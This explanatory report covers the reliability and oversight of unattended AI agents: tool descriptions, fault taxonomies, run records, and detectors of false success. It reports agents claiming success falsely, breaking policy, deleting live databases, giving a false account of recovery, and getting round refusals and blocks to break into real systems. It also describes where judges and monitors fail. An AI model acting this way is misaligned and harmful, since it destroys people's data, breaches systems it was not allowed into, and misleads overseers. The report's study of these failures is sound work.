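The main example is a tool that fetches past share prices. Its description required either a period or "start and end", but didn't define start and end as inputs or give a date format. When users asked what had happened around last March, the agent requested several years of prices. It got the answer, but slowly and expensively. When the tool was changed to have inputs called `start_date` and `end_date`, with a stated format, the agent requested only the dates it needed.

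When Hasan and colleagues had a model fill in everything missing from the descriptions, agents' success on a benchmark rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the number of steps rose by 67% and performance fell in about one case in six. Removing the examples from the fuller descriptions made no measurable difference. The 97.1% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many tools are hard to use, because the standard behind it includes material that agents can do without.

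Good descriptions thus had a large effect on which server a model chose and a modest effect on whether agents finished their tasks. The effects can differ because choosing among five servers that do the same job doesn't decide whether the job gets done. It makes sense for tool maintainers to first state a tool's purpose, inputs and side effects correctly, and then test any longer description before adopting it.

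### Faults that developers report

Bug reports show what goes wrong once people use a server. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) started with 3,282 bug reports from 279 Python projects. They found 407 that concerned MCP itself and assigned 419 labels to the faults in them.

| Where the fault lay | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tools and the services they use | 133 | 31.7% |
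| The link between the server and the application that runs the agent | 120 | 28.6% |
| Installing and running the server | 115 | 27.4% |
| Documentation | 29 | 6.9% |
| Ordinary programming mistakes | 22 | 5.3% |

Many of these faults are easy to notice. For example, a missing software package stops the server from starting, or the application looks for the server in the wrong folder. Only five labels concern tools that record an operation as successful although it didn't have the intended effect. Such faults aren't necessarily rare, because people report the problems they notice, and they notice a server that won't start much sooner than a setting that never changed.

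Taraghi and colleagues' survey of developers supports the same conclusion. Faults in handling a tool's response, such as oversized results, incompatible formats and unclear errors, account for only 18 labels. Yet two-thirds of the respondents had encountered them, a larger share than for any other kind of fault.

In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) focused on faults that appear while a server is running. They confirmed 833 discussions of such faults from 473 projects and sorted them into 11 categories, 27 subcategories and 73 specific types. The 55 developers they surveyed had encountered an average of 20 of the 27 subcategories, and every subcategory was familiar to at least one of them.

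One of their examples is a server that accepts a configuration setting and then ignores it. The server keeps running, so an uptime monitor would not detect the fault. Dip and colleagues injected a very similar fault, in which a search service ignored one of the conditions and still reported success. Their experiment therefore tested a realistic kind of fault.

Neither taxonomy provides the fault rates that the experiments lack, because a fault reported once may have affected one person or a thousand. Estimating how often a tool fails requires counting its calls as well as its failures.

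### Missing labels on web pages

An agent that reads a page's accessibility tree depends on the labels the page's developers wrote. A button with an icon but no text appears in the tree without a name.

WebAIM (2025), a web accessibility organisation, scans the home pages of a million leading websites each year with an automatic checker. WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* (2026) reports that the average number of detected errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 in the 2026 scan. The table compares detailed figures from that scan, given in Search Engine Journal (2026), with those of the year before.

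| Share of home pages with | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one form field without a label | 48.2% | 51% |
| At least one empty link | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| At least one empty button | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| Any detected failure | 94.8% | 95.9% |

News Wire's *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (2026) describes the rise in failing pages as the first since 2020. The rise may not mean much yet, because according to WebAIM, 95.9% of pages also failed in 2024, with an average of 56.8 errors, so the 2026 figures roughly match those from two years earlier. A scan of finished pages also can't show whether AI helped write them.

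The scan covers only home pages, where a typical form is a search box or a newsletter sign-up. It does not reach pages behind a login, such as the refund page that a shop's staff use. Automatic checks also miss many problems. They can detect that a button has no name, but they might well pass a list in which every checkbox is named "Toggle Todo". Shops have particular reason to check their own pages, since shopping sites averaged 71.2 errors in 2025, about 40% more than the average site.

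The effect of a missing label depends on the agent. According to Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* (2026), Playwright's MCP tools use only the accessibility tree, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent works mainly from screenshots, and other agents combine the two. An agent that uses screenshots can recognise a shopping-basket icon even if the button has no label.

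Measuring the effect of labels would require removing them from a set of pages, changing nothing else, and comparing how agents perform. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) ran a similar test but restricted the agent instead of changing the software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 60 everyday computer tasks normally, with only a keyboard, and with a magnified view of the screen. Search Engine Journal gives its success rates as 78.3%, 41.7% and 28.3%, respectively. The average number of mouse and keyboard actions per task rose from 105 to 211 with only a keyboard and to 306 with the magnified view.

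These results show that an agent can lose much of its ability when it has to work as many disabled people do, but not how an unlabelled field affects an agent with its usual controls. In all three conditions, the agent often completed every intermediate step and then left out the last one, such as clicking "Save" or "Apply". A settings page can then look finished in a screenshot even though the software has stored nothing. A page could make this easier to detect by showing "unsaved changes" as text.

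Pages also often lack a sign that an agent can read to tell whether an action worked. A Search Engine Journal article describes a project in which an agent had to submit web forms. The forms worked, but the site confirmed each submission only visually, so the agent couldn't tell that it had succeeded and tried to submit again. A confirmation in the accessibility tree would have removed this operational ambiguity. The example is one person's account, without any counts.

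With declared tools, an agent can bypass a page's markup. The same article reports that on 5 August 2026, Shopify, which provides software for online shops, switched on WebMCP tools for every shop built with its own theme language, without the owners having to install anything. When the writer tried the tools a day later, a product search worked, but an attempt to buy something ended in an internal error. Shopify may well have fixed this since. Because the shops share an interface, one mistake by the platform can affect all of them, though a single repair can also fix the problem everywhere.

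Accessibility.build's *W3C's AI Era Paper* (2026) describes a discussion paper from October in which the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body, warns developers against changing how they use ARIA to suit agents. ARIA is a set of attributes that add accessibility information to a page, and screen readers read much of it aloud. Some developers may be tempted to put extra instructions for agents in their pages' labels, but a blind customer would then have to listen to them. An ordinary label such as "Refund order A-1043" works for both the customer and the agent.

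## Recorded agent runs and the detection of hidden failures

A shop that leaves an agent to work overnight needs to know in the morning which runs went wrong. It can sometimes find out from the trajectory, the full record of a run with its messages, tool calls and results, but not from an audit of its tools. The hardest failures to find are false successes, in which an agent claims to have completed a task although the state of the software shows otherwise.

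### What the record must hold

If an agent tells a customer that a €24 refund is on its way, and the customer writes a week later that no money has come, whoever investigates needs several things from the record of the run.

| Part of the record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Tool call and its arguments | Whether the agent asked for €24 on the right order |
| Result, with its status field | Whether the shop reported a success |
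| State of the order before and after | Whether a refund exists, and whether this call created it |
| Identifiers | Which result belongs to which call, and which entry in the accounts belongs to both |

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) would also log the rules in force and whatever the user said and did. A reviewer can then check the agent's statements and actions against the shop's policy, and what it told the customer against what the tools returned. Without the policy, a log may show that the agent refunded a mug but not that the deadline for refunds had passed.

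OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for such records, so that monitoring products from different companies can read them. It stores each operation as a span, an entry with a start, an end and named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span called `execute_tool` for an agent's tool calls. They recommend recording the tool's name and an identifier for the call, and require an error type if the call ended in an error. Arguments and results are opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. The conventions define no field for the state of the software before or after the call.

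With the default settings, an unsignalled failure therefore leaves the same kind of span as a successful refund, with a tool name, an identifier and no error. Retries are also hard to follow, because a repeated request normally gets a new call identifier, and the idempotency key that would link the two attempts is one of the arguments the default leaves out. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, with a reference to it in the span. This suits unattended work well. A shop can also add its own fields for the order's version before and after each call.

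The conventions are not finished. Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a blog post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. They include a standard way to attach an evaluator's verdict to a run, but something else has to produce the verdict.

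### How often agents claim success falsely

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for false successes in public records from τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. A program detects failures by comparing the final database with the correct one, regardless of what the agent said. Of 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 failed. Advani searched the closing messages of the failed runs for claims such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and for admissions such as "I cannot". This method labelled 616 of the failures as false successes. A person who read 200 of the runs agreed with the labels for 91.5% of them.

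| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes | Admitted failures | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In airline and retail, about one run in ten ended in a false success. The labels don't separate agents that did nothing from agents that did the wrong thing.

In telecom, the simulated customer could also check the result. An agent can't easily keep claiming success when the customer can reply that the phone still has no signal. Advani suggests that this check may explain the low rate of false successes, but treats it as a hypothesis, since telecom produced only 15 of them and its tasks differ from the others in more than one way.

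False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email and shopping. Agents there write "success" or "fail" into a database when they finish, and separate tests check the state of the apps. Agents had written "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs. This figure is a poor guide to current agents. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished. Advani also excluded runs that stopped without writing a status.

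It still shows the limits of an agent's status report on its own work. In the two remaining designs, about seven in ten reports of success were false. The declared retrieval status in the earlier fabrication experiment worked much better, probably because the agent only had to recognise one unusable reply rather than judge a whole task.

### Model judges against simple classifiers

A detector gives each run a score for how suspicious it looks. The usual measure of such scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counted as half:

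AUROC = P(*s*<sub>bad</sub> > *s*<sub>good</sub>) + ½ P(*s*<sub>bad</sub> = *s*<sub>good</sub>).

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Advani tested five models as judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge read a run, answered whether the agent had completed the task, and gave its level of confidence. Advani compared the judges with simple text classifiers, which count words and pairs of words, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn from labelled runs which ones are associated with false success. For AppWorld, Advani used only three of the judges, and both the judges and the classifiers worked from the sequence of calls the agent made.

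| Runs | What the detector had to tell apart | Best judge | Classifier, on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | False successes from real ones | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| AppWorld | False successes from admitted failures | 0.54 | 0.95 |

On the customer service runs, Advani tried five prompts, including one that told the judge to go through the run turn by turn. Three judges also received the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. No judge scored above 0.64 in any setup, and the best score came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed. Confident language seems to have misled the judges, since they rated false successes as far less likely to be failures than admitted failures.

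The classifiers did not depend on such trust, because they had learned from the database results how failed runs in this setting tend to read. Advani's labels depend partly on phrases in the closing message, so a classifier might just relearn those phrases. But a classifier trained on everything except the closing message did almost as well, so the signs of failure must be spread through the run.

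The AppWorld result is much less informative than it looks, because every run in that comparison had failed. A perfect judge of task completion would answer "no" every time and score 0.5. The classifier's 0.95 measures how well it separates false successes from admitted failures, which anyone can do by reading the status field. It doesn't show that the classifier can tell false successes from real ones.

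Advani also reports that if reviewers read the most suspicious 10% of customer service runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. Let *π* be the share of runs that are false successes, and *f* the share that a detector flags. Recall, the share of false successes it finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are right, must then satisfy

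recall × *π* = precision × *f*.

The classifier's precision of 50% implies that about 7% of its test runs were false successes, while the judge's precision of 58% implies about 45%. The judge's share is higher because Advani tested the judges on a small sample with similar numbers of false successes and other runs. In such a sample, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs could find only about 22% of the false successes. The AUROC comparison, 0.64 against 0.83, is fairer evidence because AUROC doesn't depend on *π*.

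Classifiers also transfer badly between domains. When Advani trained one on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the average score was at most 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to 0.83. If 2% of a shop's runs are false successes, finding 100 of them would mean checking about 5,000 runs by some other method.

### Newer judges and what they see

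Judges from late 2026 have done much better on web tasks. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 runs from *AgentRewardBench*, a collection of web-agent runs labelled by experts. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus and pplx-decider 1.2, a model built for quick decisions, each reached an AUROC of about 0.92. Each received the agent's steps and the accessibility tree of the final page, which can show whether a change took effect.

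Better models, more evidence and easier failures may all have contributed to the improvement. The judges had to separate successful runs from failures of every kind, not only those that ended in a confident false claim, so the result doesn't show how they would do on Advani's runs. Unintended side effects remained hard to find, and the quick decision models scored at most 35% on them in F1, which combines precision and recall.

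Judges differ in the kind of mistake they make. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six judging methods on 931 phone runs, using five models, and found that no method was best throughout. In the hardest cases, one model mostly rejected good runs while another mostly accepted bad ones. A strict judge is usually safer for unattended work, if somebody has time to review the runs it rejects.

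Recordings of long on-screen runs can also be too large for some judges to process. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) asked judges to assess desktop runs step by step, which meant sending up to hundreds of screenshots in one request of about 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle such a request.

In *trajectory-judge*, Hadi Mohammadi (2026) isolated the effect of what a judge sees. The experiment used a simulated support desk where a script handles every case correctly. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs by changing one step in each and kept 100 clean runs. In 200 of the faulty runs, the reply to the customer was unchanged. One such fault was issuing a refund without checking that the order was eligible.

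A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the unchanged-reply faults, depending on their type. That looks like partial success, but the judge flagged the matching clean runs just as often, since it had received identical text. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting the difference

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean counterparts flagged,

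which was zero for this judge. When the same model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean runs. When it saw every step but had to judge only the reply, Δ was 0.69. Both the evidence and the question mattered.

The step-by-step judge still had a serious gap, because it rarely compared the reply with the steps. Mohammadi added one of four invented sentences to the reply in each of 50 otherwise correct runs, and the judge missed 41 of them. In one run, the agent's reply claimed that it had cancelled a subscription that appeared in no tool output. The judge went through the six steps, found them in order and passed the run with 92% confidence. It caught one of the four sentences every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

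A judge should therefore get a separate instruction to match each claim in the reply with a tool result, although Mohammadi didn't test such an instruction. If a claim is a number, ordinary code can do the matching, as in the answer monitor described earlier.

Injected faults are also more clear-cut than real ones. When the Qwen model ran the support desk itself, a rule-based checker found 13 bad runs out of 60, all because the agent stopped too early. The step-by-step judge flagged only six of them, and some of those it missed ended with a reply that read as if the issue had been resolved.

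### Run length and the faulty step

Some of a detector's apparent skill may require no understanding of the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined 660 customer service runs by a small Llama model, 64 of which succeeded. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.716. A Mistral judge, which labeled 99% of the runs as failures, scored 0.433.

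The best detector compared the agent's activations (the numbers a model computes internally) with those from successful runs, and scored 0.787. It needs access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have. When Naagarajan and Streif removed every run with a tool error, so that the remaining failures had no visible sign, the detector scored 0.624.

Run length is an unreliable sign of failure. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, while failed retail runs were slightly shorter. Run length is still a useful baseline for other methods, because there is little evidence that a detector works if it can't beat a step count. Advani did not compare the classifiers with this baseline, so it is unclear how close a step count would come to their 0.83.

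Naagarajan and Streif found that a text-based detector's score depended on which model played the customers. The detector, which compared the wording of each run with that of successful runs, scored 0.805 with GPT-4o and 0.547 with an open model, although the agent was the same. A detector developed on simulated customers may therefore fail with real ones.

Finding the faulty step is harder than detecting the failure, partly because many failures don't have one. Naagarajan and Streif define the decisive step as the earliest action after which the agent can no longer reach the goal. To find it, they replay the run up to each change the agent made and test whether the correct actions could still complete the task. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In the rest, the agent stopped before completing the task, and they labelled the point where it stopped.

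Under this labelling, the trivial rule of always naming the last step was right in 67% to 96% of cases on the three sets of runs where giving up was most common, and no method that Naagarajan and Streif tested did better there. The rule fell to near chance among failures with a real decisive step. These made up 87% of failures for GPT-4.1 in telecom but 2% for the small Llama model in retail.

Some methods can locate faults. On one set of runs by teams of agents, the best published system identified the right step in 52% of cases, compared with 16% for always choosing the first step. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge found the exact step in all 209 cases where it had detected a fault in an action the agent took. Each of those runs had only one fault, whereas Naagarajan and Streif cite a collection of real traces that averages four errors per run.

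If a shop's agent issues a wrong refund, someone has to find that call in the record to reverse it. There is no such call to find if the agent gave up, so the shop needs to check which required action is missing from the record.

### When false successes are rare

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 runs are false successes, a detector that catches 80% of them and flags 10% of the other runs raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

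| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False successes | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Other runs | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| All runs | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged runs, or 14%, are false successes. In general, if *r* is the detector's recall and *a* its rate of false alarms,

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *a*(1 − *π*)).

In this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6% for half of the flags to be correct.

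Naagarajan and Streif report the same effect for their best detector. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, its precision is 25% if 5% of runs fail and 6% if 1% fail. Small tests can miss this problem. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 3.6%. At that rate, nearly half of its flags would be wrong if 5% of runs were faulty.

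Such a detector is still useful if people review what it flags. They would find 16 false successes in the 114 flagged runs, compared with an average of two in 114 runs chosen at random. The detector should not act without review, for instance by reversing every refund it flags, because it would reverse about six good refunds for each bad one.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

In the reverse of a false success, the agent reaches the correct final state but breaks rules on the way. Cao and colleagues call this "corrupt success". For example, an agent that issues refunds without checking eligibility will often be right, because most customers who ask are eligible. The database then looks correct, but an agent that keeps skipping the check will later refund someone who isn't eligible.

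Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A GPT-5 judge received the shop's or airline's policy, the correct answer and the whole transcript. A successful run counted as clean only if the agent had followed the policy and described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

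| Model | Retail, all successes | Retail, clean successes | Airline, all successes | Airline, clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In the retail domain, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but a lower one when corrupt successes were excluded.

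These figures count serious and minor violations equally, so an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does. In GPT-5's airline runs, about a third of the violations were actions the policy didn't allow. Another 19% were mismatches between what the agent said and what it did, often because it agreed to do something and then never made the call.

The judge was fairly reliable when it reported a violation. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline runs and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model. This is compatible with Advani's poor results for judges, because checking only the flagged runs measures precision, not how many violations the judge missed. The judge's task was also easier, because it could compare a written rule with a recorded action, while Advani's judges had to work out whether a change had taken effect.

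*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a similar pattern on τ²-bench with an automatic checker called AgentPex. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 contained at least one breach of procedure. One of the checker's scores predicted which runs would fail with an AUROC of only 0.680. Checking either procedure or outcome is therefore a weak substitute for checking the other.

Code can check some rules without a judge. In Mohammadi's support desk, it caught every refund issued without an eligibility check and raised no false alarms on the clean runs. But coded rules can be too strict. Another rule, which required the tools to be used in a fixed order, caught every use of a wrong tool but also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other rules had passed.

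### Choosing among the checks

The options differ mainly in what a company must have before it can use them.

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State check | Access to the records and a statement of what must be true | Broken procedures, and anything the statement leaves out |
| Second party | A person or program that sees the result independently and can object | Mistakes that the second party doesn't notice or report |
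| Classifier | Many labelled runs from the same kind of work | Failures in new tasks or new wording |
| Model judge | The full record, the rules and precise questions | Confident claims that no tool result supports |

State checks should come first because they don't depend on how the record of the run reads. A shop doesn't have a correct final database for every task, as a benchmark does, but it can check a weaker condition on every run. For example, a program can check that every refund promised in a reply appears in the accounts for the same order and amount. This is a postcondition check done after the run instead of during it. It would catch a refund that the agent promised but never issued, but not an issued refund that the customer should never have received.

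A second party is the next best choice, although there is less evidence for it. The customer is often the easiest one to involve. If a message states the amount and the date by which the money should arrive, the customer can check both. This works less well when the mistake favours the customer, and it doesn't work at all for internal records that no customer sees.

Classifiers and judges are better at deciding which runs a person should read first. A classifier is fast enough to use on every run, taking about a millisecond per run in Advani's test, compared with four seconds for a judge. But a judge can be used without labelled examples, and it is the only automatic option for checks that are hard to write as code, such as whether the agent described a policy correctly. A company can label some runs with its state checks and then use those runs to test both the classifier and the judge.

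Reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged runs to learn what the detector misses. In the example above, the 886 unflagged runs contain four false successes, so a random sample of 300 would contain between one and two on average. If a sample of that size contains none, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its unflagged runs are false successes.

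## Incidents and working practice where nobody watches each step

Most of the experiments above took place in simulated shops and offices, where mistakes harmed nobody. In four incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents deleted live data or entered systems they had no permission to use. The people and companies involved have published enough to outline what information each agent received from the software and how long it took anyone to notice what had happened.

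### A deleted database and a false answer about recovery

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs programs from requests in ordinary language. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and over 1,196 company records. According to SaaStr, the agent had run database queries that returned no results and then issued destructive commands. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin also had not realised that the app used the same database for testing and live data.

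The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but Lemkin found that the rollback worked. He reported both in his posts of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces.

SaaStr calls the answer deception, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's recovery documentation. The Stack points out that this documentation said a rollback also reverses database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the options. Having no access to the documentation would explain why the agent lacked this information, but not why it stated a guess as fact. A user who believed the answer would have given up on data that could still be restored.

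Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, giving the agent the documentation and adding a mode in which it can only plan. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, so it can't delete anything through it even if it misreads an empty result. The copy can lag slightly behind the original, so there is still a risk that the agent may check before a recent change appears.

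### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The company's live database disappeared on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss that weekend in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. It needed a token, a secret string that authorises requests, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent deleted the volume with one request, and the whole thing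 took nine seconds. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and Railway's programming interface did not require confirmation or warn that the volume held live data.

Crane noticed almost at once and contacted Railway within ten minutes. The backups seemed to be gone too, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of.

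Railway later recovered all the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, but the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on the dashboard, so the people trying to repair the damage were also working from false information.

Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab says that some could be limited to a workspace or a project, but admits that the page for creating tokens didn't make this choice obvious. Both are partly right, since these limits existed but Abdelwahab describes no ordinary token limited to one kind of operation, such as managing web addresses.

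When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane presents this reply as a confession, but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to an accusing question. It is still plausible that the agent guessed, given how little information the request contained about what it would delete.

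The danger also existed without agents. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer reported losing a volume on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made through the dashboard, which left deletions by programs and agents with none. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface now get the same 48 hours.

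Such a delay is more useful in unattended work than a confirmation step, because someone only has to notice the mistake before the delay ends, rather than be present when it happens. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen.

The repair also made the interface harder to read. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, describes deleting a volume, receiving a message that it was gone and then finding it still on the list. The customer thought the deletion had failed and repeated it several times, but each request had worked and the volume was being retained for 48 hours. An agent that checks a postcondition could easily make the same mistake. As the customer suggested, a message such as "queued for deletion — retained for 48h" would have prevented the confusion.

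### Security tests connected to the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In each test the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target computer. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts said which systems the model was allowed to attack. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no person taking part.

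Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it tried to abandon the task and found no way to do so. This last case suggests that any harness should always give an agent a working way to stop and report that it can't continue.

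Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had believed what the prompt told them. Anthropic's September assessment puts more of the blame on the models. It describes "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

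The evidence for this change comes partly from re-running the models from chosen points in the record with altered information. Mythos 5 carried on when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same tool outputs without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The false statement in the prompt and the open connection contributed to every incident, but a clearer signal would probably have helped far more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

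Anthropic found the incidents only by searching old transcripts. Its first scan covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the January incident with Opus 4.6 because it left out a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that incident in August, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is conducting an independent investigation.

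### A research question that led into a government portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal model about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The model had trouble finding the figures. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and read internal files and unpublished statistics. The portal holds aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records.

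Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates are Australian.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
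| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

The portal's blocks gave the agent a clear signal to stop. According to Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had been told "no" and had found a way around the blocks. The government's systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI found it while reviewing old runs after a separate incident, in which its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

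In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. It has since added network restrictions and monitoring. The model had been running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so OpenAI's own permissions were part of the cause.

OpenAI attributed the weeks between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, while Albanese objected to both the wait and the use of a public inbox. Despite this checking, the September email was inaccurate. It said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's later account said the model had accessed some. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary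 hearing in October that it is better to inform people early, "even with partial information".

Better messages to the agent would therefore have prevented only some of these incidents. At PocketOS, a reply that named the live service using the volume might well have stopped the deletion. But the Medicare portal had already refused, and Mythos 5 already had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. When a model treats a refusal as an obstacle to get around, the software has to make the action impossible, for example by closing the connection or issuing a narrower token. These limits would also have prevented the incidents where the model merely misunderstood.

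### How people supervise agents

Much of the published data on everyday supervision of agents comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude Code, its coding agent. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a study the company published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without approving any of its actions about 20% of the time, while users with 750 or more sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

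That is a sensible way to supervise, but it needs someone watching. It is also hard to tell how much of the change reflects growing trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study's text, notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may just be people adjusting the setting to suit themselves as they learned the product.

The study provides little evidence about overnight work, since half of all turns lasted under about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns changed much in length, with the top one in a thousand growing from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Longer runs do happen now. A customer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, which is marketing material, describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes to review in the morning.

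The default has also changed since the study. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" standard on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode an automatic filter (a classifier) decides which of the agent's actions may go ahead, so the user no longer has to approve each one. If the filter blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which means that an agent running overnight waits until morning.

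### Why frequent requests weaken checking

Anthropic justified the change partly by how often users approve permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that they approve 97% of them. Resilient Cyber discusses an earlier figure of 93%.

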